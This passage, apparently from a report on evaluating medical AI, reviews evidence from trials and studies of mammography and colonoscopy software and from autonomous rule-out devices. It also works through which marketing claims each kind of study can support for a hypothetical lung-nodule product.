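CAD spread anyway, helped by a higher payment from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity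 was significantly lower with it, although the researchers advise caution because this was a subgroup result.

Lehman and colleagues attribute the gap between laboratory and clinic partly to false marks. Even if CAD helped radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women, they would have to pick out that one correct mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Radiologists therefore had good reason to dismiss most marks, which made the algorithm's high sensitivity of little use. However, the researchers cite a large reader study of digital mammograms that matched what happened in practice, where CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations.

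These US studies tested CAD as an addition to radiologists' usual reading. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, instead tested it as a substitute for a second radiologist.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used newer software, Transpara 1.7, partly in this substitute role. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 105,934 women joined the trial at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as usual. In the other group, the software's score determined the next step.

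| Transpara score | Radiologists reading | Help from the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score only |
| 8–9 | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of reading a case. They were also told to recall women whose examinations scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting and always made the final decision.

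Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines both sets of results.

| Result | With software | Two radiologists without software |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
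| False-positive recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the group with software (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. This is strong evidence that the arrangement can save work without reducing detection.

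The evidence on interval cancers is less clear. Their rate was 12% lower with the software, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is within the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin, so the software was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* presents the 12% as an established reduction. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

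The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Without the software, some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening round, in which case the women still benefited from earlier detection. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Chance also affects both numbers. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many of the cancers were overdiagnosed, because finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. However, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and the trial found no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer (abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue).

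Stored cases could have suggested a larger effect on interval cancers. Before the trial began, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, examined earlier mammograms from 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Larsen and colleagues found that in Norway, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers. In MASAI, however, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-scoring 1%, despite the instruction. They were right to reject many of these warnings, because the false-positive rate would otherwise have risen, but they may also have rejected some correct ones.

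MASAI tested the software, scores, marks, instructions and number of readers together, so it can't show which part produced the gain. It also can't show whether one radiologist does better with Transpara than without it, because two radiologists read each exam in the control group. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist with different software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a smaller gain than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the software or from how radiologists used it.

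The trial also included problems that reader studies usually remove. Transpara failed to analyse the examinations of 342 women, who received standard reading but still counted in the software group. Sánchez notes that cancer detection among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it, a gain of about 20%. The gain later rose to 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the software better, although the increase could be chance.

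The 16 radiologists were mostly experienced, and the trial used one AI product and one manufacturer's mammography machines. Its results are therefore good evidence for similar Swedish clinics. A hospital that changes the thresholds, hides the scores or uses less experienced readers would be using a different human-AI system.

### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM, an observational study within Germany's screening programme, covered more varied conditions. It included 12 sites, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023 and analysed 461,818 after excluding those with missing results or cancelled examinations.

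Two radiologists read every examination, whether or not they used the software, Vara MG. The software labelled an examination "normal" if it rated cancer very unlikely. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious examinations clear, the software's safety net showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. An examination was in the software group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer, and in more than half of that group only one did.

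Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. They could already see the "normal" label in the worklist, and some read the examinations with that label in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because everyone's marks were easier to show at a consensus meeting if all the readers had used the same viewer, and because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study.

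The choice biased the comparison by putting more of the likely cancers in the control group. In the software group, 59.4% of examinations had the "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. A simple comparison would therefore understate how useful the software was for finding cancer. Differences between radiologists could also distort the results, because those who recall many women might use the software more often.

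To correct for this, the researchers first estimated a propensity score, $e$, for each examination. This is the probability that an examination with the same label and the same readers would be in the software group. They then gave each examination an overlap weight:

$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} 1-e & \text{in the software group} \\ e & \text{in the control group} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two radiologists use Vara for 80 of 100 examinations with the "normal" label. Each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2, and each of the other 20 gets a weight of 0.8. Both groups then have a total weight of 16, so this combination of readers and label counts equally with and without Vara. If the two radiologists always used Vara, $e$ would be 1 and their examinations would have no weight, because there would be no examinations without Vara to compare them with.

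| Result per 1,000 women | Software group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was higher with the software in both analyses, but the adjustment increased the gain from about 8% to 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It also changed the effect on recalls from about 16% more to 2.5% fewer, so the finding that recalls did not increase depends heavily on the adjustment.

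There are good reasons to take the adjusted figures seriously. Eisemann and colleagues tested several methods in a simulation, and adding age, breast density and screening round to the model did not change the gain. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval (−9.9% to 11.6%) was too wide to rule out a moderate remaining bias. Because the label has only two values, the adjustment would also not fully correct for bias if radiologists moved the most suspicious of the unlabelled examinations to their usual viewer. The researchers had to change their analysis plan after learning how radiologists were choosing between viewers, and some of them worked for Vara's manufacturer. A randomised trial would have avoided most of this uncertainty.

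PRAIM is especially useful because it recorded how radiologists responded to the alerts. Vara showed the safety net in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The study could not yet show how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

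In situ cancers made up a larger share of the gain than in MASAI. After adjustment, they accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. This makes overdiagnosis a greater concern, and the results on interval cancers, which might help resolve it, were not yet available. The product was updated ten times during the study, including three updates to the AI models, so the results come from several versions.

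### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes any polyps that could become cancer. Software can mark possible polyps on the live video, but only those the endoscopist brings into view. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. A higher ADR is associated with better cancer prevention, but the rate does not measure cancer directly.

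*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 8.1 percentage points, and a trial of Olympus's ENDO-AID in which the ADR rose by about 20% in relative terms. These trials are good evidence that endoscopists find more adenomas with the software than without it on the day of the examination.

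Budzyń and colleagues then looked at how endoscopists who had been using ENDO-AID performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and a processor switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in about the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

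| Examinations | Number | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Without software, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without software, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With software, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The ADR without software fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect deskilling, meaning that the endoscopists became less attentive or less able without the software. They mention an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used polyp-detection software.

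The decline is a warning, but the study is weak evidence of its cause. All the endoscopists had used the software, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software's introduction to 1,382 afterwards. Endoscopists may have hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the ADR, while the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which would raise it.

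Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 hardly changed the result, so these factors probably don't explain the fall. The heavier workload could still explain it, as could differences in the reasons for referral, which were unknown for more than a third of patients. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, so the fall could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

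*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, describes research by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign against deskilling. Researchers need to compare endoscopists exposed to AI with unexposed endoscopists over the same period. Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials.

Deskilling would also affect how to interpret earlier trials. In the Polish data, the ADR with the software was about 3 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations from the same period, although a gap of this size could be chance. It was also about 3 points lower than before the software was introduced. If using the software weakens endoscopists' unaided performance, trials in which the same people work both with and without it could exaggerate its benefit. This could also apply to MASAI, whose radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's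 mammograms to read.

### Agreement with reader studies

In both MASAI and the 2019 Transpara reader study of mammography, sensitivity was higher with the software and specificity was no lower. This agreement is encouraging, but the studies are only loosely comparable because MASAI used a newer version of the software and compared mostly single reading with double reading.

The absolute figures from the reader study do not carry over to screening. With the software, specificity was 79% in the reader study, which used US radiologists and a set of cases with a higher share of cancers than in normal screening, and 98.5% in the MASAI trial. A hospital that used the reader study's figure to plan its follow-up clinics would expect about 21 false alarms per 100 healthy women instead of fewer than two.

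Reader studies also did not measure the largest effect on workload. The 44% reduction in readings in MASAI came from the triage rule, which the 2019 study had not tested.

Some findings could come only from clinical practice. A reader study normally requires everyone to use the software on the assigned cases, so it would not have shown that German radiologists were switching viewers. It also ends too soon to show whether months of use change a clinician's unaided skills. But reader studies are still better for measuring sensitivity and omission errors. A prospective study of NoduleMark with 10,000 people would include only about 50 cancers, so the confidence interval for radiologists' sensitivity of 84% would run from about 71% to 92%. The software would miss only about five of those cancers, too few to show much about omission errors.

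### Whether to require trials before approval

Requiring a trial before approval could keep useful software from patients for years. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its primary result appeared in January 2026. By then, the version of Transpara it tested was no longer the newest. If the software really helps radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, they would find about 140 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened without it.

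Trial size is another obstacle. If NoduleMark raised the number of lung cancers found from 4.0 to 4.5 per 1,000 people, a conventional randomised trial would need about 265,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few manufacturers could afford this, and a small company with a good product might give up.

The history of CAD is the best argument against early approval. CAD cost the US more than $400 million a year, and radiologists still used it for most screening mammograms in 2015, even though Lehman and colleagues found no benefit. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on their study, Joshua Fenton argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. Early approval can let a product become routine before anyone knows whether it helps.

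The objection is a convincing argument against requiring every manufacturer to run a trial like MASAI before approval, especially one that waits for interval cancers, but a much weaker argument against measuring actual use at all. Recalls and workload can be measured soon after screening, and MASAI's safety analysis was published in 2023, well before its final result. If radiologists using NoduleMark recalled 10% of 10,000 people in a short prospective study, the confidence interval would extend only about 0.6 percentage points either way. Such a study, together with a reader study that included enough cancers, would provide useful evidence before approval, and the manufacturer could follow rarer outcomes afterwards.

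Studies after approval need to be planned before the software arrives. PRAIM had to correct for radiologists' choices about when to use the software, whereas the Polish centres used a processor that switched it on or off by date. Hospitals introducing NoduleMark could also switch it on or off by date. They could also measure their radiologists' unaided performance beforehand, then compare their performance over time with that of radiologists who do not yet have the software.

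## Software that decides without a clinician

In the trials and routine-use studies above, a clinician made the final decision about every patient. A few products now sold in the EU decide some cases without a clinician. They usually work by rule-out, in which the software clears the examinations it rates as clearly normal and clinicians read only the rest.

When the software clears a patient, its output is the decision. No radiologist can dismiss a correct finding or catch a missed one, so a standalone test on suitable cases measures the decisions these patients will receive. Algorithm-only accuracy is therefore closer to clinical performance here than for any advisory product.

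The rest of the system still matters. A radiographer has to take a usable image, and the manufacturer has to set the rule that decides which examinations go to a radiologist. Someone has to notice if the software becomes less accurate, for example after a clinic buys a new machine. Radiologists also read the remaining cases, which contain nearly all the cancers. If $Se$ is the share of cancers that the software refers to radiologists, and $r$ is the share of those that the radiologists find, then

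$$\text{Team sensitivity} = Se \times r$$

This is the earlier formula for team sensitivity with $b = 0$, because nobody checks the cases that the software has cleared for missed cancers. Measuring $r$ still requires a study with readers.

### Clearing half of the women screened

Suppose 100,000 women attend breast screening and 600 of them have cancer. The software clears half of the women, including six with cancer.

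| | Cleared by the software | Left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 6 | 594 |
| Women without cancer | 49,994 | 49,406 |
| Prevalence | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The negative predictive value is 49,994 out of 50,000, or 99.99%. Clearing half of the women at random would still give 99.4%, because 99.4% of them don't have cancer. But random clearing would miss about 300 cancers, or 50% of the total, while the software misses six, or 1%. The share of cancers missed shows the difference much better than the predictive value does.

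Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, applied Mirai, an open-source model, to 114,229 screening mammography examinations from one US centre. At one of the thresholds they tried, Mirai would have cleared 75% of the examinations with a negative predictive value of 99.7%, but the cleared examinations included 223 of the 864 cancers (26%).

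In the invented example, the prevalence among the remaining women doubles from 0.6% to about 1.2%. Researchers usually estimate the effect of rule-out by applying the software to old mammograms and assuming that radiologists would have made the same decisions on the remaining ones. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) call this the assumption of consistent behaviour. It may be wrong because, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, radiologists would have fewer examinations to read, see cancer more often and know that the software had not cleared these women. They might therefore find more cancers, but also recall more healthy women.

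A small change in the radiologists' behaviour could outweigh the software's errors. Suppose two radiologists reading every examination would find 450 of the 600 cancers, including four of the six that the software clears. They would therefore find 446 of the other 594, a sensitivity of 75.1%.

| Radiologists' sensitivity for the remaining cancers | Cancers found | Change from reading everyone |
|---|---|---|
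| 74.1% | 440 | 10 fewer |
| 75.1% (no change) | 446 | 4 fewer |
| 76.1% | 452 | 2 more |

Each percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to about six cancers. If the clinic also replaced two radiologists with one, and this lowered sensitivity by five points, the radiologists would miss about 30 more cancers. None of these changes would show up in a test of the algorithm.

### What existing reading would have missed

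In the example, counting all six cancers in women the software cleared overstates the harm, because the existing double reading would have missed two of them as well. Compared with double reading, the software's clearing decisions led to four fewer detections.

Bernstein and colleagues call these two measures the gross and net false omission rates. Here they are 6 and 4 per 50,000 cleared women. In the researchers' own data, radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers that Mirai cleared, so the net loss was 141. The researchers then consider that radiologists might find more cancers in the remaining examinations, where 66 had been missed. Finding 30% of those would reduce the net loss to 121. At a lower threshold, which clears 36% of examinations, finding 30% of the missed cancers in the remaining examinations would offset the whole loss.

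The 30% is hypothetical. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the actual value in a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which radiologists read first without the software and then with it at different rule-out thresholds. A manufacturer can therefore need a reader study even for software that makes its own decisions.

It would also be unfair to compare the software's 99% sensitivity in the example with the radiologists' 75%. The software refers half of all women to a radiologist, whereas radiologists in European screening programmes recall only a few percent for further tests. Radiologists would also find more cancers if they flagged half of the women.

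Many of the cancers that double reading misses only come to light years later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports 39 months of follow-up of women in the UK's National Health Service, over which the first radiologist's sensitivity was only 43.7%. A shorter follow-up would miss some of the cancers in scans that rule-out software clears.

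Rule-out has a benefit besides saving time, because a woman whom the software clears cannot receive a false alarm from a radiologist. As Fan and colleagues explain, a simulation that assumes consistent behaviour can therefore only show sensitivity staying the same or falling, and specificity staying the same or rising. To weigh one against the other, they use a relative utility:

$$U_{\text{rel}} = \frac{U_{TP} - U_{FN}}{U_{TN} - U_{FP}}$$

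The ratio is the value of finding a cancer instead of missing it, divided by the value of clearing a healthy woman instead of recalling her. Earlier research estimated it at about 162 for US screening, assuming that experienced radiologists already strike the right balance. Finding one cancer would then be worth as much as avoiding about 162 false alarms.

Fan and colleagues applied this approach to a Norwegian simulation, with a separate estimate of the ratio because European radiologists recall fewer women.

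| Examinations cleared | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.2% |
| 30% | 6.0 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.1% |
| 70% | 5.3 | 1.2% |

Overall utility fell as the software cleared more women, and the researchers could not conclude that rule-out improved screening. Their calculation leaves out the radiologists' time, and saving that time is the main reason for using such software. Bernstein and colleagues also object that any particular value for the ratio is hard to justify, economically or ethically.

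### Vara's certificate and the study behind it

Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received a Class IIb certificate under the MDR for "autonomous triage" in organised breast screening. The software may report an examination as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read each examination that the software does not report as normal. The company says the product is the first breast AI certified anywhere for this use.

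The certificate allows Vara to sell the product but does not oblige any screening programme to use it. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, does not expect programmes to adopt the mode immediately, and any rollout has to follow national guidelines. In Germany, where Vara is based, two radiologists read each mammogram under a binding national guideline, according to Eisemann and colleagues.

Vara cites PRAIM, its large German study, as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous triage. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. Vara has not said which notified body assessed the product, and the file that body reviewed is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains the evidence on autonomous triage that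 PRAIM does not provide.

PRAIM did not test the autonomous mode, but after the study Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of examinations labelled "normal". Cancer detection in the software group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower.

The higher detection rate comes from the examinations the software didn't clear, where its safety net prompted radiologists to look again. Clearing women can't raise the rate, because it can only cause cancers to be missed. The calculation also leaves the radiologists' decisions on the uncleared examinations unchanged, with two readers for each, whereas the certificate allows one.

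PRAIM helps to estimate the net loss. With double reading, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software labelled "normal", or 1.7 per 10,000. Autonomous triage would miss these cancers. The rate was 1.3 per 10,000 in the software group and 2.3 in the control group. This difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. But the label may also have made them look less carefully, in which case the higher figure better estimates what ordinary reading would find.

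Clearing all these examinations would also have avoided 3,022 false alarms, about 67 for each missed cancer. That would be too few to justify the missed cancers by the US ratio of 162, but that ratio may not suit Germany and again doesn't account for the time saved.

Other studies tested the clearing step on stored cases. Vara describes a retrospective study of 24,501 examinations in which the software handled the cases for which its confidence was high and left the rest to radiologists. The set included 2,396 interval cancers, a category for which PRAIM did not yet have counts. Hovda and colleagues tested Vara on a million Norwegian examinations and showed which cancers received low scores. The published evidence is weaker on how radiologists read the remaining cases when they know nobody will read the others.

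### A trial of automatic clearing in Córdoba

A Spanish trial called AITIC came closer to testing this kind of workflow, but with a different product, Transpara 1.7. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 31,301 women took part. Two radiologists read each woman's examination without AI. The same examinations also went through a second process, in which the software classed those with a score of 1 to 7 as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

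| | Double reading without AI | Automatic clearing and AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The second process found more cancers with 64% fewer readings, but recalls rose too much to meet the trial's non-inferiority margin. As in PRAIM, the extra cancers must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the software's support.

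Double reading found 24 cancers that the AI process missed. The software had cleared 11 of them, and radiologists working with the software had failed to recall the other 13. Testing only the clearing step would therefore have left out more than half of these misses.

Nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were in women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. The software cleared about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, so there were roughly 10 detectable cancers per 10,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and 2 per 10,000 cleared mammograms. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a manufacturer should not assume that a clearing threshold is equally safe for both types of image.

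The trial is good evidence that the workflow can find more cancers with less reading. It could not compare interval cancers between the two processes, because every woman went through both. Standard double reading also served as a backup for every woman the software cleared, and a clinic that adopted the workflow would lose this protection.

### Monitoring cases that nobody reads

Murphy reports in *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that the Córdoba researchers wanted automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software in place before any such workflow is introduced. Experience in the UK supports these safeguards. When Google's mammography software ran at 12 screening sites without affecting care, the new data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the software's threshold.

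Vara attributes its certificate largely to its own monitoring system, ATMON. The system sets and checks the threshold at each site and tracks changes in the mammography machines, cancer detection and recalls. If these measures fall outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Such a system can detect a sudden change, for example when a new machine doubles the share of women cleared. Missed cancers are much harder to detect. At the rate in the worked example, a site that clears 10,000 women a year would miss about one cancer among them. If the true rate doubled, it would miss about two, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Having radiologists reread 1,000 cleared examinations would not help much, since the sample would probably contain no cancers. Programmes would need to combine results from many sites and follow the women for years.

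### Autonomous devices for chest X-rays and eyes

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its Class IIb certification in 2022, four years before Vara's. When ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray with high confidence as showing nothing that needs action, it writes the report and no radiologist reads the image. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. An unofficial copy of the EU's device register, beudamed, lists ChestLink as on the market under the MDR. Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

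The published studies of ChestLink match its certified use better than PRAIM matches Vara's, because they examine which X-rays the software would clear. According to AuntMinnie, a Danish study of 1,529 patients found that ChestLink could remove up to 28% of normal X-rays from radiologists' work. In a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, described by Oxipit (2022), it referred 99.8% of the abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones (its specificity).

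A larger UK study is weaker evidence of accuracy because it measured how often ChestLink agreed with clinicians. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, researchers compared the software's results with 82,761 clinician reports, which a language-processing program had sorted into categories. If a clinician and the software both missed a tumour, the comparison would count the software as correct.

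IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It works in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result. The Next Web reports that the FDA authorised it in April 2018 and calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. That authorisation applies only in the US and is not evidence that the device meets the MDR.

Unlike Vara and ChestLink, IDx-DR gives the result for patients with signs of disease as well as for those without. No specialist checks a positive result before the patient receives it, so the software's specificity determines how many healthy people are told they may have the disease. A standalone test can measure both false positives and missed cases, but only if the photographs come from staff and cameras typical of primary care clinics and the results include patients whose photographs the software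 could not read.

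## Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Because NoduleMark is only advisory, its manufacturer has to check each claim on the label and in the brochure against a study that measured the same thing. The table does this for six claims the manufacturer might want to make.

| Claim | What to measure | Design | Comparator | Commonest overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Detects nodules with 92% sensitivity" | Share of nodules the software marks, and its false marks | Standalone test on stored cases | None beyond the reference standard | Presenting 92% as the share a hospital will find |
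| "As accurate as a radiologist" | Sensitivity and specificity of the software and of radiologists | Standalone test, with radiologists reading the same cases and a margin set in advance | Unaided radiologists typical of those in practice | Comparing sensitivity alone |
| "Helps radiologists find more nodules" | Change in radiologists' sensitivity and false alarms | Reader study | The same radiologists unaided | Inferring help from the software's own accuracy |
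| "Shortens reading" | Time from opening a scan to finishing the report | Timed reader study, then a study in routine use | Reading without the software | Applying laboratory timings to a clinic |
| "Safe for non-specialists" | Non-specialists' misses and false alarms, including when the software is wrong | Reader study and usability test with non-specialists | Whoever would otherwise read the scan | Extending specialists' results to everyone |
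| "Reduces missed cancers" | Cancers missed, including those that doctors diagnose later | Reader study with confirmed cancers, then a trial or a controlled study in routine use | Current practice | Treating nodules as cancers |

### One set of results applied to six claims

Suppose ten radiologists read 200 stored screening scans twice, once with NoduleMark and once without, at least four weeks apart. When they use NoduleMark, they see its output while reading the scan (concurrent reading), with the threshold at 60. An expert panel found one solid nodule of at least 6 mm in half the scans and none in the other half. The results below are invented. They are based on nodules, whereas NoduleMark's earlier sensitivity of 90% was based on people with cancer.

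| Average result | NoduleMark alone | Radiologists unaided | Radiologists with NoduleMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules found, out of 100 | 92 | 78 | 86 |
| False alarms, out of 100 scans without nodules | 25 | 8 | 12 |

The claim "Detects nodules with 92% sensitivity" is supported but needs qualifying. The test included only 100 nodules, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%. The word "nodules" is also too broad, because the test included only solid ones. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 CE-marked products in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* and found that 14 detected solid nodules. Only two supported detection of nodules next to the lining of the lung, and none supported detection of growths inside the airways. A more accurate claim would be that NoduleMark, on its own, marked 92% of solid nodules of 6 mm or more and placed at least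 one mark on 25% of scans without nodules.

The manufacturer cannot claim that the software is "as accurate as a radiologist", because it found 14 more nodules than the unaided radiologists but raised about three times as many false alarms. At a higher threshold, the software might match them on both measures. The manufacturer could then make the claim for that threshold, but not for the version hospitals would install, which uses a threshold of 60.

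The manufacturer can claim that NoduleMark "helps radiologists find more nodules" if the gain of eight nodules is statistically reliable. A confidence interval of 3 to 13, allowing for variation between readers and between cases, would meet that condition because it excludes zero. The manufacturer should also report the four extra false alarms per 100 clear scans. It can't claim that radiologists using NoduleMark find as many nodules as the software does alone.

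NoduleMark circled 92 of the 100 nodules and missed eight. Suppose that radiologists found 74 of the 92 and four of the eight without the software, and 84 of the 92 and two of the eight with it, for a total of 86. With the software, they found ten more of the nodules it circled and two fewer of those it missed, but they still overlooked or dismissed eight correct circles.

Whether the claim "shortens reading" is true depends on the mix of scans. Suppose NoduleMark cuts the average time for a scan with a nodule from 420 to 360 seconds, but raises it from 300 to 315 seconds for a clear scan because radiologists have to dismiss false circles. In the laboratory study, where half the scans have a nodule, the average falls from 360 to about 338 seconds. In a clinic where 20% do, the average is 324 seconds with or without the software, so the claim would be false there.

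The claim "safe for non-specialists" has no support because no non-specialists took part. Suppose a new study finds that trainees detect 55% of nodules unaided and 75% with NoduleMark. The manufacturer could then claim that the software helps trainees find more nodules. But a hospital that replaced its radiologists with trainees using NoduleMark would find 75% of nodules instead of 78%. For a hospital with no specialists, it is fairer to compare trainees using NoduleMark with unaided trainees. In both cases, the word "safe" also requires evidence on false alarms and on what trainees do when the software is wrong.

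The evidence also doesn't support the claim "reduces missed cancers", because most nodules are harmless. If ten of the 100 nodules were cancers and radiologists already found nine unaided, the eight extra nodules could all be harmless. A reader study with enough confirmed cancers could show that radiologists overlook fewer cancers on stored scans when they use AI. A claim about patients also needs follow-up, because radiologists can find more cancers at screening, as they did in MASAI, without a proven fall in cancers that appear later.

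### What "an aid to diagnosis" implies

A manufacturer that dropped all six claims and called NoduleMark "an aid to diagnosis" would still have to prove what that phrase implies. The MDR defines clinical performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose "as claimed by the manufacturer", and the notified bodies also count claims that are obvious without being stated. The phrase implies that radiologists who use NoduleMark diagnose more accurately, or equally well with less effort. The software's 92% sensitivity does not establish either.

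The manufacturer could object that "aid" limits the claim and means only that the doctor makes the diagnosis. A ruler also aids diagnosis, and nobody asks its maker to compare doctors with and without it. This is fair for some software. In an earlier review, also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) suggest that accuracy alone may be enough when an algorithm takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take. They add that further studies might only raise the price.

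The comparison with a ruler suits software that measures a nodule the radiologist has already found, but not NoduleMark, which directs the radiologist's attention. Eye-tracking evidence from mammography suggests that readers look less at places the software has not marked, so software of this kind can make some decisions worse. At a minimum, the manufacturer should show that NoduleMark does not make radiologists less accurate overall.

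Team-NB does not accept a statement that a device has no clinical benefit, because nobody could then conclude that its benefits outweigh its remaining risks. It also rejects the argument that a benefit limited to patient management or public health makes clinical data inappropriate.

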